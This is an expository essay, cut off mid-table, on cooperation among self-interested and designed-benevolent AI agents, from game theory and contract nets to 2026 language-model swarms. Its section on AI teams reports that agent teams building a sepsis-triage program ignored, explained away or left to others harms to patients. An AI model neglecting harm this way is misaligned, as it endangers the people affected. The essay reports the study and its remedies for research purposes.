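# Cooperation among self-interested AI agents, compared with cooperation that is designed in

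## Common goals, partial conflict and pure conflict

A multi-agent system is a set of computer programs or robots, called agents, that act in the same environment and affect one another's results. Sometimes one owner runs the whole system and can give every agent the same goal. Often, though, the agents act for different people or firms and prefer different outcomes, as when the planes of several airlines have to share one airport. Such agents can still gain a good deal by working together, but they need a reason to start cooperating and to keep doing so, which is hardly an issue when all the agents share one goal.

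Kraus (1997), in *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, distinguishes agents with a common goal from self-interested agents using an example from web trade, where each firm has automated agents that buy and sell for it. Two agents of the same firm both work for the firm's benefit. They help one another because a designer gave them a common goal or made them helpful, and neither has to gain by helping. The assumption that all agents in a system are like this is called the benevolent agent assumption. A seller agent from one firm and a buyer agent from another each try to do as well as possible for their own firm. They need a reason to cooperate, and they may have one because cooperation can benefit them both.

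Those two are self-interested in a technical sense that is milder than the everyday one. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines a self-interested agent as one that has its own description of which states of the world it likes and acts to bring them about. Such an agent can like states in which others do well, and it need not wish anyone harm. A program that negotiates freight rates for a famine-relief charity is self-interested in this sense because it pursues the charity's aims, which are unselfish, against those of the shipping company.

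### Payoffs, equilibrium and the cost of not agreeing

The terms in this section come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one agent. Game theorists usually take payoffs as given, but for a program, somebody has to write them. Kraus describes a group of data servers that had to agree on which of them would store each new dataset. Before the researchers could apply game theory, they had to build a payoff function from storage costs, retrieval costs and the distances between servers.

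A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, if no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be a poor result for every agent. The usual test for this is Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome is better for at least one agent and worse for none. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare judging outcomes to receiving payments in several currencies without knowing the exchange rates. Ten units of one currency and three of another are worth more than nine and three at any exchange rate, but whether they are worth more than nine and four depends on the rate.

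The disagreement outcome is what each agent gets if they reach no agreement, and it sets the least that each will accept. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give the example of two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Each can set up at the airport, where there are 80 customers, or at the beach, where there are 200, and if both choose the same place they divide its customers equally. One vendor earns $3 a customer and the other $1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. If the $1 vendor moved to the airport, they would make $600 and $80, which is $280 more in total, but that vendor would refuse to move without a side payment, since $80 is less than the $100 it makes at the beach. In Kalai and Kalai's solution, the vendor at the beach pays the other $160, so they end up with $440 and $240, and both do better than they would without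 a deal.

### One story with three sets of payoffs

Schelling (1980) uses one story in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, to show the different ways two sets of interests can be related. Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty are on separate trains and cannot communicate. Each must choose whether to get off at the next station or ride on to a later one. Only the payoffs change from one version of the story to the next. The tables list Holmes's payoff first and use Shoham and Leyton-Brown's numbers for games with the same structure.

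Suppose that both men win a prize if they get off at the same station, whichever it is.

| | Moriarty: next station | Moriarty: later station |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes: next station | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Holmes: later station | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This makes them a common-goal team, whose members rank all outcomes in the same way but need not receive equal amounts. Neither man has any motive to mislead the other or to hold back, but they can easily fail. Two of the four cells are equally good equilibria, and the table gives no reason to choose one over the other. If each man tosses a coin, they miss each other half the time. This is a coordination failure, a bad joint result caused by actions that do not fit together, whether or not the goals conflict.

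Schelling reports an experiment by O. K. Moore and M. I. Berkowitz in which two teams of three played a zero-sum game against each other. Teammates sat apart and could talk only by telephone, all six telephones were on the same line, and nobody could arrange a code in advance. Teammates wanted the same thing, but they had to tell each other something useful without telling the other team. A designer who gives agents a common goal removes the problem of motive but does not solve this communication problem.

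Now let Holmes win if they get off at different stations, and Moriarty if they get off at the same one.

| | Moriarty: next station | Moriarty: later station |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes: next station | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Holmes: later station | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so a cell that is better for Holmes is worse for Moriarty by the same amount, and every outcome is Pareto-efficient. Tossing a coin to choose between outcomes does not help, because averages of these payoffs also add up to zero. No agreement could therefore make both men better off than they would be without one, so they have nothing to negotiate. They do have a reason for secrecy, since neither can settle on a station that the other might guess. In the only equilibrium, each chooses a station at random with equal odds.

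Schelling points out that pure conflict of this kind ends as soon as one side can threaten damage or offer compensation, because there is then something to bargain over. Combining two pure conflicts has the same effect, unless both sides value the stakes in the same proportion. For example, agents A and B might contest two prizes, one worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the other worth 1 to A and 3 to B. A coin toss for each prize gives each agent 2 on average, but if each takes the prize it values more, both get 3. Pure conflict is also a meaningful category only for two parties. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that any game can be made formally zero-sum by adding an idle player whose payoffs offset the others'.

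In the remaining version both men want to meet, but Holmes gains more from meeting at the next station and Moriarty from meeting at the later one.

| | Moriarty: next station | Moriarty: later station |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes: next station | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Holmes: later station | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Textbooks call this table the Battle of the Sexes, after a story about a couple who want to see a film together but disagree about which one. The conflict is partial because either meeting is better for both men than missing each other, but they disagree about which meeting is best. Schelling remarked that English has "partners" for people with a common interest and "opponents" for people in pure conflict, but no very good word for this relation. He called the situation a mixed-motive game. "Mixed" describes each player's relation to the other, as part partner and part opponent, and does not imply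 that either is unsure what he wants.

Game theorists had done their best work on zero-sum games and then applied the same methods to everything else. Schelling proposed treating zero-sum games as one limiting case and games in which the players' interests coincide completely as the other, with mixed games between them as the normal case. The Nobel Prize committee (2005) credited him with stressing that almost all decisions involving several people mix conflicting and common interests. Researchers who study learning agents have been slow to follow. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, observe that the field's standard test environments have mostly been either cooperative games such as Hanabi or zero-sum poker variants. Supply chains, joint ventures and licensing deals lie between these extremes.

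### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its two parts

The most famous mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two suspects sit in separate rooms, and each can cooperate with the other by keeping silent or defect by confessing. Any payoffs in the right order work, and 5, 3, 1 and 0 are a common choice.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

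In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So both players defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium and the only one of its four outcomes that is not Pareto-efficient.

Software can end up in the same position. In an example from Shoham and Leyton-Brown, two people share a network, and each can run either a correct program, which slows down when traffic is heavy, or a defective one, which does not. If both programs are correct, each user's data arrive 1 millisecond late. If both are defective, the delay is 3 milliseconds. If only one is defective, its user has no delay and the other user's data arrive 4 milliseconds late. Each user therefore has a shorter delay with the defective program, whichever program the other runs. Letting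 the two users talk beforehand would not change this, because an unenforced promise does not affect the delays.

Such a game can be divided exactly into common interest and conflict. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, write any two-player game as the sum of a team game and a zero-sum game. If the players' payoffs in some outcome are *a* and *b*, the team game gives each player the average, (*a* + *b*)/2. The zero-sum game gives the first player (*a* − *b*)/2 and the second player (*b* − *a*)/2. The Prisoner's Dilemma divides as follows:

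| First player, second player | Payoffs | Common part, for each | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

The common part favours cooperating. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating raises the average from 2.5 to 3 if the other cooperates, and from 1 to 2.5 if the other defects. But defecting adds 2.5 to the player's opposed part in either case. The dilemma arises because this gain is larger than the loss of 0.5 or 1.5 in the common part. Defecting therefore gains a player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, as in the original table.

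Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out what two players should get if they can make enforceable agreements and pay each other. Each receives the best payoff in the team game, plus or minus a correction for who has the advantage in the zero-sum game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma neither player has an advantage, so the correction is zero and each gets 3. For the hot-dog vendors, the team game gives each $340 and the correction is $100 in favour of the vendor with the better margins, so that vendor gets $440 and the other gets $240.

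This method requires payoffs that are comparable between agents, because it adds and subtracts them. Kalai and Kalai meet this requirement by assuming that the players can pay each other in money that is worth the same to both. Without a common unit of this kind, the split is arbitrary. An agent's payoffs represent only its own preferences, and multiplying them all by ten does not change those preferences. But if only the first player's payoffs are multiplied by ten, the common part becomes 16.5 for mutual cooperation and 25 for the outcome in which the first player defects and the second cooperates. The "team" would then do best by letting the first player exploit the second, although neither player's preferences have changed. The argument for defecting avoids this problem because it uses only the order of each player's own payoffs, which is all that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's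 *Prisoner's Dilemma* takes the numbers to express.

Where a common unit exists, the split also shows how much an agent would have to care about the other before it cooperated. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run on language models, defines a mixed-motive agent's payoff as α times its private payoff plus (1 − α) times a payoff that the group shares, where α is between 0 and 1. If the shared payoff is the average of the two players' payoffs, the common part stays the same and the opposed part shrinks to α times its former size. With the numbers above, defecting is better against any partner when α is above 0.6, and cooperating is better against any partner when α is below 0.2. Between those values, each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does.

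At α = 0 the two agents rank every outcome the same way, so a designer who sets that value has built cooperation in. At α = 0.1 each agent would still rather exploit the other than be exploited, but they cooperate anyway, so some conflict of interest can remain without harming cooperation.

### Quarrels over shares and social dilemmas

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players know what cooperating would consist of, but each is better off not doing it. When Holmes and Moriarty both want to meet, neither gains anything by getting off alone, and once they have agreed on a station, neither has a reason to break the agreement. Their only problem is deciding who gets the better deal.

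*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls such cases bargaining problems and defines them as games with several Pareto-efficient equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences. When the game is symmetric, the agents can toss a coin that both can see, which gives each the same expected payoff. Asymmetric games are harder. Suppose that one meeting pays 4 to the first agent and 1 to the second, while the other pays 2 to each. The first meeting has the larger total payoff, 5 against 4, but the second gives more to the worse-off agent. A coin toss between them, worth 3 and 1.5 on average, maximises the product of the two expected payoffs, which is a third respectable standard of fairness. Two companies might separately train their negotiating agents on different standards and find on deployment that the agents hold out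 for different meetings and get nothing, even though each is being fair by its own standard.

*Social Dilemmas (1980)* gives the standard definition of a social dilemma: each individual gets a higher payoff by defecting, no matter what the others do, but all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. Among two-player games, only the Prisoner's Dilemma fits this definition. Some recent work defines the term more broadly. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games (2026)* requires that mutual cooperation be better for each player than mutual defection or cooperating alone, and better for the pair than having one player defect on the other. It also requires at least one of two temptations to defect. Either defecting on a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one (greed), or defecting on a defector gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one (fear).

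In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both greed and fear tempt players to defect. If the highest payoff drops from 5 to 2 and the others stay the same, only the fear remains. The game is then a Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or each settle for a hare. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium and the best outcome for both, but a hunter who doesn't trust the other to hunt the stag will go for a hare.

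Chicken has greed without fear, and it shares features with both bargaining problems and social dilemmas. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve (cooperate) or keep going (defect). Suppose a driver gets 4 for keeping going while the other swerves, 3 if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 0 for a crash. If neither driver randomises, there are two equilibria, and in each of them one driver swerves while the other keeps going. Both equilibria are Pareto-efficient and the drivers disagree about which is better, so Chicken meets Stastny and colleagues' definition of a bargaining problem. Each driver is also tempted to exploit a cooperative partner, so *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas (2025)* counts Chicken as a weak social dilemma, meaning that some cooperation survives in equilibrium, though less than would be best.

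In Chicken, an agreement that one particular driver will swerve holds by itself once both drivers believe it, because swerving is the best reply to a driver who won't. An agreement that both drivers will swerve, or that both players will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, holds only if something changes the payoff from defecting.

### Reasons to cooperate

For self-interested agents in partial conflict, the possible reasons to cooperate come down to a few, which can also work in combination.

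- A gain from exchange. An agent accepts a deal because it does better than it would under the disagreement outcome, as the vendor does who takes $160 to leave the beach. This may not be enough to make the agent carry the deal out: by pocketing the money and staying at the beach, the same vendor would make $260 instead of $240.
- An enforceable promise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting gains a player at most 2, so any certain penalty larger than 2 makes cooperating the better choice against every partner.
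- Future dealings. An agent that expects to meet the same partner again may forgo a gain today for the sake of how the partner will treat it tomorrow.
- Concern for the other. If an agent gives enough weight to its partner's payoff, cooperating is simply what it prefers, and it needs neither a penalty nor a second meeting.

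## Cooperation built into the contract net and early sensor networks

The earliest systems of cooperating programs needed none of these reasons, because the same engineers wrote all the programs for a single purpose and made helping the others part of the code. The field was called distributed problem solving. One of its standard applications in the late 1970s was a network of sensors and computers spread over a large area. The computers had to keep an up-to-date map of the vehicles moving through the area, and no single computer had enough information to draw it alone.

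*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) lets the computers, or nodes, in such a network decide among themselves which does which piece of work, through something like a call for tenders. A node with a task to hand out is the task's manager, and the node that carries it out is the contractor. Any node can take either role, and a contractor that splits its task and hands out the parts becomes their manager. Because no node controls the whole network, no single failure can stop it.

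### The signal task

Smith's example comes from a simulated network that is setting itself up. Some nodes have plenty of processing power but no sensors, while others have sensors but can do little more than extract the basic features of a signal. The processing nodes need these features, and the signal task is to supply them.

Node 25, a processing node, begins by broadcasting a task announcement with the type of task, its own position and a deadline for bids. An eligibility condition restricts bidding to nodes that have a sensor and are in the same area as node 25. A bid specification requires each bid to include the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors. Each node that hears the announcement checks its own eligibility and stays silent if it does not qualify. Node 25 does not check eligibility itself, so the protocol relies on nodes to rule themselves out honestly.

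A sensor node may receive several such announcements. It ranks them by its distance from each manager and sends the nearest manager a bid just before that manager's deadline. Node 42's bid to node 25 gives its position and lists three sensors, two of type S and one of type T. It contains no price, because nodes in Smith's network do not pay each other. (Prices came into the protocol later, with rival delivery companies.) Node 25 treats the description as true. If node 42 listed a sensor it did not have, it could win a contract it could not fulfil and leave a gap in the map, and no rule of the protocol would punish it. But it would gain nothing, since a contract brings only work. Managers can therefore safely rely on bids, but only while nodes have nothing to gain from winning contracts.

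Node 25 uses the bids to pick a set of nodes that covers its area with a suitable variety of sensors. Its award to node 42 names two of the three sensors. Node 42 cannot refuse the award, because bids are binding. Smith chose this rule to limit message traffic, since every transaction would need at least one more message if nodes could refuse awards. In a market, the same rule would protect a buyer from a seller who found a better offer. Node 42 then does the work and reports its results. Node 25 can end the contract with a termination message, which also ends any subcontracts, and it owes node 42 nothing for work already done.

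Only idle nodes bid, and even they can decline tasks that fit them poorly. An idle node can wait for a closer manager, or rank a task so low that it never bids on it. When a manager skips the tender and sends a task straight to a chosen node, that node may refuse and give its reasons, for instance that it lacks the necessary procedures. Smith also let a manager that received no bids ask why, and nodes could reply that they were busy, that they were ineligible or that they had ranked the task low. Depending on the replies, the manager waits, loosens its conditions or announces the task again. A node saving its capacity for its own owner could reply "busy" every time, and the manager would keep waiting. Smith did not need to guard against this, because his nodes had only the network's tasks to do.

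The contract net assumes the most goodwill when nodes share information. A node that receives a request, meets the eligibility condition and has the information sends it, and Smith remarks that no task-specific decision is needed. Nodes share programs as well as data, so a node that lacks a procedure can ask another for the code. Rival firms would find it very hard to decide whether to answer such requests.

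### Different ideal partners, same goal

Managers and contractors in the signal task choose partners by different criteria. For managers, the best contractors are well spread over the area and have a good mix of sensor types, while for sensor nodes, the best manager is the nearest one. Smith considered the protocol's ability to handle such different viewpoints an advantage.

The sensor node and the manager still share the goal of making a good map. The sensor node ranks nearby managers higher because communication over a short link is less likely to fail, and failed communication makes the map worse. It gets no benefit of its own from the shorter link. The manager prefers well-spread sensors because they also improve the map. Each node applies the part of the test for which it has the information. The sensor node has information about which managers are in reach, and the manager has information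 about which other sensors are available. If all this information were in one place, a single ranking of complete assignments would be enough, and it would not conflict with any node's goals. That would change if the nodes had separate owners. A sensor's owner might insist on the short link to save power, even when a distant manager needed the sensor more.

Choices that are each sensible can still fit together badly. In *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, Davis and Smith (1981) imagine two managers, A and B, who each receive bids from contractors X and Y and rate the bids from 0 to 1.

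| | Contractor X | Contractor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Manager B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both managers rate X above Y. If both award X their tasks, X has to queue them while Y stays idle. Matching A with Y and B with X gives a total rating of 1.6, compared with 1.1 for matching A with X and B with Y, but A cannot work this out without knowing B's ratings. Exchanging that much information before every award would cause delays and congest the channel. Davis and Smith accepted the poorer matches, which did not seriously harm performance in their few experiments.

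In a footnote they suggest that this is a variety of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The comparison seems loose, because a prisoner who knows everything still does better by confessing, whereas manager A has no reason to hold on to X once it knows B's ratings, since both managers are working on the same map. A would want something for giving up X only if the managers were self-interested, like the hot-dog vendor who took a payment to leave the beach.

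Davis and Smith openly assumed that nodes would cooperate, by which they meant "benevolent problem solving behavior" among systems that were entirely willing to accommodate one another. They contrasted this with networks that link computers with separate jobs, such as payroll, order entry and process control, where cooperation means compromise between conflicting wishes. Their own network had a single task, and they were building it from scratch. When a system has one owner, benevolence is hardly an assumption, since the owner can make it true by writing the code. Defences against lying would use up scarce communication even though no node had a motive to lie. The critics who challenged the assumption a few years later were considering other kinds of system.

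### Honest nodes with wrong results

Smith's protocol works best when a problem splits into fairly independent tasks. *The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed* (Lesser and Corkill, 1983) studies the same sort of sensor network but stresses how much the parts depend on one another. A vehicle that one node detects should soon appear in the next node's area, at a similar speed. A node that relies on one acoustic sensor will report vehicles that do not exist, miss real ones and put others in the wrong place. The nodes therefore need one another's data, but there is far too much raw data to send.

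Lesser and Corkill let nodes send one another conclusions that might be wrong. Each node uses the data it has to produce tentative results, such as the probable type, speed and rough location of a vehicle. A neighbouring node can use this result to guide the search of its own noisy data. If it finds a matching vehicle, both results become more credible; otherwise, one of them needs revising. The nodes keep revising and exchanging results until they converge on an acceptable map, even though many intermediate results are incomplete or contradict one another. Lesser and Corkill called such systems "functionally accurate, cooperative". The approach suits vehicle monitoring because an early mistake delays the correct map but never rules it out, although there may be little time to spare.

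They had some evidence that this could work. *Distributed Interpretation* (Lesser and Erman, 1980) reported a pilot experiment in which the nodes were three complete copies of Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech. Each copy received one stretch of a spoken utterance and had to help work out the whole. The copies exchanged only high-level guesses about phrases, and each decided for itself what to work on and what to send. The network performed well. When the experimenters deleted up to half of the messages, performance declined only gradually, because the nodes could often make up for a missing message by doing more computation.

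The same experiment exposed two failures. A node that had found a good solution for its own stretch could not switch to another problem, so it kept producing worse alternatives. The second failure did more damage. A node with noisy data could not find the right answer without help, but it often produced a wrong one quickly and sent it to the others. This distracted nodes working on better data and greatly delayed the correct solution.

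All three nodes had the same goal, and the noisy node did harm by sharing openly, as a cooperative node is supposed to do. The common goal gave the nodes a reason to send useful messages but no way to tell which messages were useful. Three nodes are very few, and Lesser and Corkill conceded that speech is not a realistic task for a distributed network. They expected coordination to become the dominant problem in networks of tens or hundreds of nodes. To study it, they built a testbed that simulated vehicle monitoring on a simplified grid. The testbed held the correct answer, so they could measure how much each message helped or hindered the node that received it. They could also vary the sensor errors, the communication channels and the authority that nodes had over one another.

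Corkill and Lesser (1984), in *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network*, proposed organizational structure as a remedy. The network gives each node a broad area of responsibility, and the node works out the details itself, weighing its own priorities against requests from other nodes. Each part of the problem must have a node that covers it, and the nodes must interact so that they can combine their results. Coordination must also save more resources than it uses. Corkill and Lesser therefore aimed for satisfactory rather than optimal coordination, because finding the optimum would take more computing and communication than the improvement justified.

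### The duty to tell teammates

Other researchers asked what makes a set of agents a team, beyond a shared goal. Jennings (1993), in *Commitments and conventions*, borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle. When it starts to rain in a park, people run to the only tree that offers shelter. Dancers might make the same movements because their choreography brings them to that tree. Only the dancers are coordinating, because each runs there as part of a joint performance. Jennings argued that all coordination rests on commitments, which are pledges that others can plan around, and on conventions, which are rules for when to reconsider a commitment and what to do then.

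Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed the best-known convention. In their single-agent theory, as Jennings describes it, an agent keeps a goal until it believes that the goal has been achieved, that it can never be achieved, or that the motive for it no longer holds. This rule is not enough for a team, because a member who found out that the goal couldn't be achieved would drop it and leave, while the others carried on or waited for a contribution that would never come.

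In Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint intentions, a member who privately concludes that the team's goal is reached, hopeless or pointless can stop pursuing it, but must then try to let the whole team know. The joint commitment lasts until that conclusion is common knowledge in the team. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of SharedPlans, from the 1990s, dealt more with planning. Teams usually begin with only part of a plan, so the members have to agree on an outline and fill in the rest as they go. Each member also intends that the others succeed in their parts, which is a reason to help them and avoid interfering with them.

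Milind Tambe's STEAM, published in 1997, turned these ideas into general teamwork rules for software agents. Tambe had worked on simulated helicopter companies whose pilots had detailed plans but no general understanding of teamwork. In one run, the scout crashed and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. Agents that used STEAM had explicit team goals and could take over a lost member's role. They also weighed the overhead of sending each message against the harm of leaving teammates uninformed.

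The duty to tell would not have stopped the noisy speech node, which reported its wrong result promptly without detecting the error. These theories assume, as Smith did, that agents are willing to cooperate, and they specify what willing agents must do for one another. They give an agent no reason to share information when it would benefit from withholding it.

### Swarms of language-model agents

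Developers no longer need special code to make agents willing to cooperate, because an owner can give the same task to many copies of a language model that already follows instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments of this kind with its Claude models.

In one of them, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and they all shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. With the model Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model produces. Agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The swarm found about ten flaws per million tokens against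 three for the independent agents, but the comparison is unfair because Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core code of each project, and about half of the swarm's finds lay elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods found roughly as many flaws per token. The swarm's agents also built tools for themselves and specialised in particular sorts of flaw, which is better evidence of useful teamwork.

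Flaw-hunting is easy to divide among agents, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil anyone else's work. To test agents that depended on one another, Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Agents proposed changes to the shared code, which then had to be merged into the main version. In the 80-agent swarms, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, but few were merged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while also doing a good deal of work on shared files.

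All the games were bad, and it made little difference whether Anthropic told the agents to form teams, prescribed the teams or appointed one agent as chief executive to assign the work. For this task, at least, the kind of organizational structure that Corkill and Lesser recommended was not enough.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice, which is a problem when a job calls for different ones. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a branch of the code with exactly the same name. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found similar crowding among agents that were not a team. Each of their 16 agents aimed only to get its own job processed on one of two servers. In one test, nine jobs remained for the last round, when server A could process six and server B two.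 After agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 had learned that A was working again after a failure, all nine chose A in all 24 runs, so only six jobs were processed and B went unused.

Self-interest does not explain this result, because an agent with eight others at A had a two-in-three chance of success there and would have been certain of success at B. If seven had gone to A and two to B, they would have completed eight jobs and no agent would have gained by switching. The agents had identical prompts and no information about which two should go to B, and a common goal would not have provided it. With two other models, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number without saying what it was for, and the agents spread out more and completed more jobs.

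Sharing information can fail among willing agents too. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact for the right one was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on the model Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models were right 17% to 36% of the time. Unlike Smith's nodes, which could ask for what they lacked, these agents didn't know what to ask for, so an agent had to realise that its own fact mattered and then persuade the others.

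### Who looks after the whole

A team can also finish its task but take less care over it than a single agent would. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found this pattern across 12 tasks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model and worked towards the same goals. In the main experiments, a manager divided a software job among eight coders, who had no direct contact with one another.

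One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, and treating just 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. Every agent knew both targets, so the conflict was between two aims they all shared.

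With Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of the sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17, so more capable models do not always make more careless teams. Lower safety scores also came with better business scores, so the teams were not simply doing worse work. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard because it comes from one decision-maker that sees the whole problem.

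Their explanation is diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own modules, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data. Teams that discovered patients would be harmed were also less likely to try to fix the problem. Some agents left it to others, explained it away or ignored it. Keeping to one's assigned part is often good behaviour, and an agent that freely rewrites other people's work can also do damage, but in these teams no agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program.

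Srinivasan and colleagues tried many remedies. The table shows each arrangement's gain over the basic team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, averaged over models. The last column shows the gain that remains after adjusting statistically for whether any agent tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over basic team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
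| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the coders, who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and was allowed to change any file. The document was a statement of safety requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. It hardly changed how often agents tested or discovered harm, and it seems to have worked by making them more cautious within their own modules. The gain from group chat was not statistically significant. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap either, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

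Two of the failed remedies resemble the theories of teamwork. One made every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The other required any coder who noticed a safety problem to report it to the manager, which is close to Cohen and Levesque's duty to tell. Neither remedy brought the teams back to the single agent's level on the sepsis job, and a duty to report does little good if nobody has run the whole program and seen it fail.

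The adjusted figures fit this explanation but do not prove it, because a regression cannot show that testing and fixing caused the better results. The model that classified the agents' behaviour also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every positive finding with a quotation from the record. On the news recommender, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The evidence for the remedy is more direct, because Srinivasan and colleagues changed the arrangement and measured the result. Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement on both jobs, though with Opus 4.6 the recommender teams still scored 8 points below a single agent. On a third set of tasks, in which teams using Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead with authority over the team was enough to raise its ethics score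 above a single agent's.

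## The Stanford papers that dropped the assumption of benevolence

In 1984 three computer scientists at Stanford, Michael Genesereth, Matt Ginsberg and Jeffrey Rosenschein, began to study how programs should act when they haven't been built to help one another. Their first reports dealt with agents that cannot communicate. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) added messages and promises in *Deals Among Rational Agents*. They were dropping what they called the benevolent agent assumption, that agents have identical or non-conflicting goals and therefore trade data freely and carry out the tasks that others request. They wrote that virtually all researchers in distributed AI had made this assumption.

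Davis and Smith treated benevolence as a feature of their own network, but Rosenschein and Genesereth saw it as a limitation of the whole field. Their examples come from settings where no single designer sets every agent's goal. Self-driving military vehicles from two NATO allies might have different missions when they meet on a battlefield, but they ought to cooperate to some extent. Even enemy vehicles might both gain by avoiding a fight for the moment. An automated secretary arranging a meeting with another secretary has to represent its own owner's wishes, so it must be able to compromise and make promises. Rosenschein and Genesereth thought negotiation would help even robots that share a single goal. A crew building a space station could run into small conflicts when fuel ran low or objects drifted away.

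In a research history on the Hebrew University's website, Rosenschein describes the 1985 paper as the first in AI to use game theory to analyse interactions between agents. Rosenschein and Genesereth's aim differed somewhat from a game theorist's, because they wanted to build agents whose behaviour they could prove rational. They therefore needed to state exactly what each agent assumes about the others.

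### How common the assumption was

Rosenschein and Genesereth support "virtually all" with seven citations. Five are to work on agents that help one another with a common task, including papers by Davis and Smith and by Corkill and Lesser. The other two are to work by Michael Georgeff. His *Communication and Interaction In Multi-Agent Planning* (1988, first published in 1983) starts from plans made for single agents and inserts messages into them so that the agents synchronise their actions and avoid harmful interactions. Rosenschein and Genesereth describe these agents as having separate goals that do not directly oppose one another, and as cooperating only to keep out of each other's way.

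Rosenschein and Genesereth also mention Thomas Malone, who had extended the contract net with ideas from economics. Malone, Fikes and Howard's *Enterprise* (1983) presented a "market-like task scheduler" for networks of computers. Such a scheduler doesn't have to drop the assumption of benevolence, because although markets suit self-interested traders, a designer can also use one to share out work among machines that all serve the same owner. For the example of the automated secretary, Rosenschein and Genesereth cite a 1975 working paper by I. P. Goldstein, *Bargaining Between Goals*.

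The claim seems fair if benevolence requires only that agents' goals do not conflict, because Georgeff's agents meet that condition. Georgeff's work is an exception if benevolence also requires a readiness to help. Rosenschein and Genesereth did not distinguish these two ideas, and later researchers disagreed about which one "benevolence" meant.

### Cooperation without communication

The 1984 reports address what an agent should do when it cannot exchange messages with its partner. The best choice depends on what the agent assumes, as in this example from *Deals Among Rational Agents*. The row agent's payoff is listed first.

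| | Column agent: A | Column agent: B |
|---|---|---|
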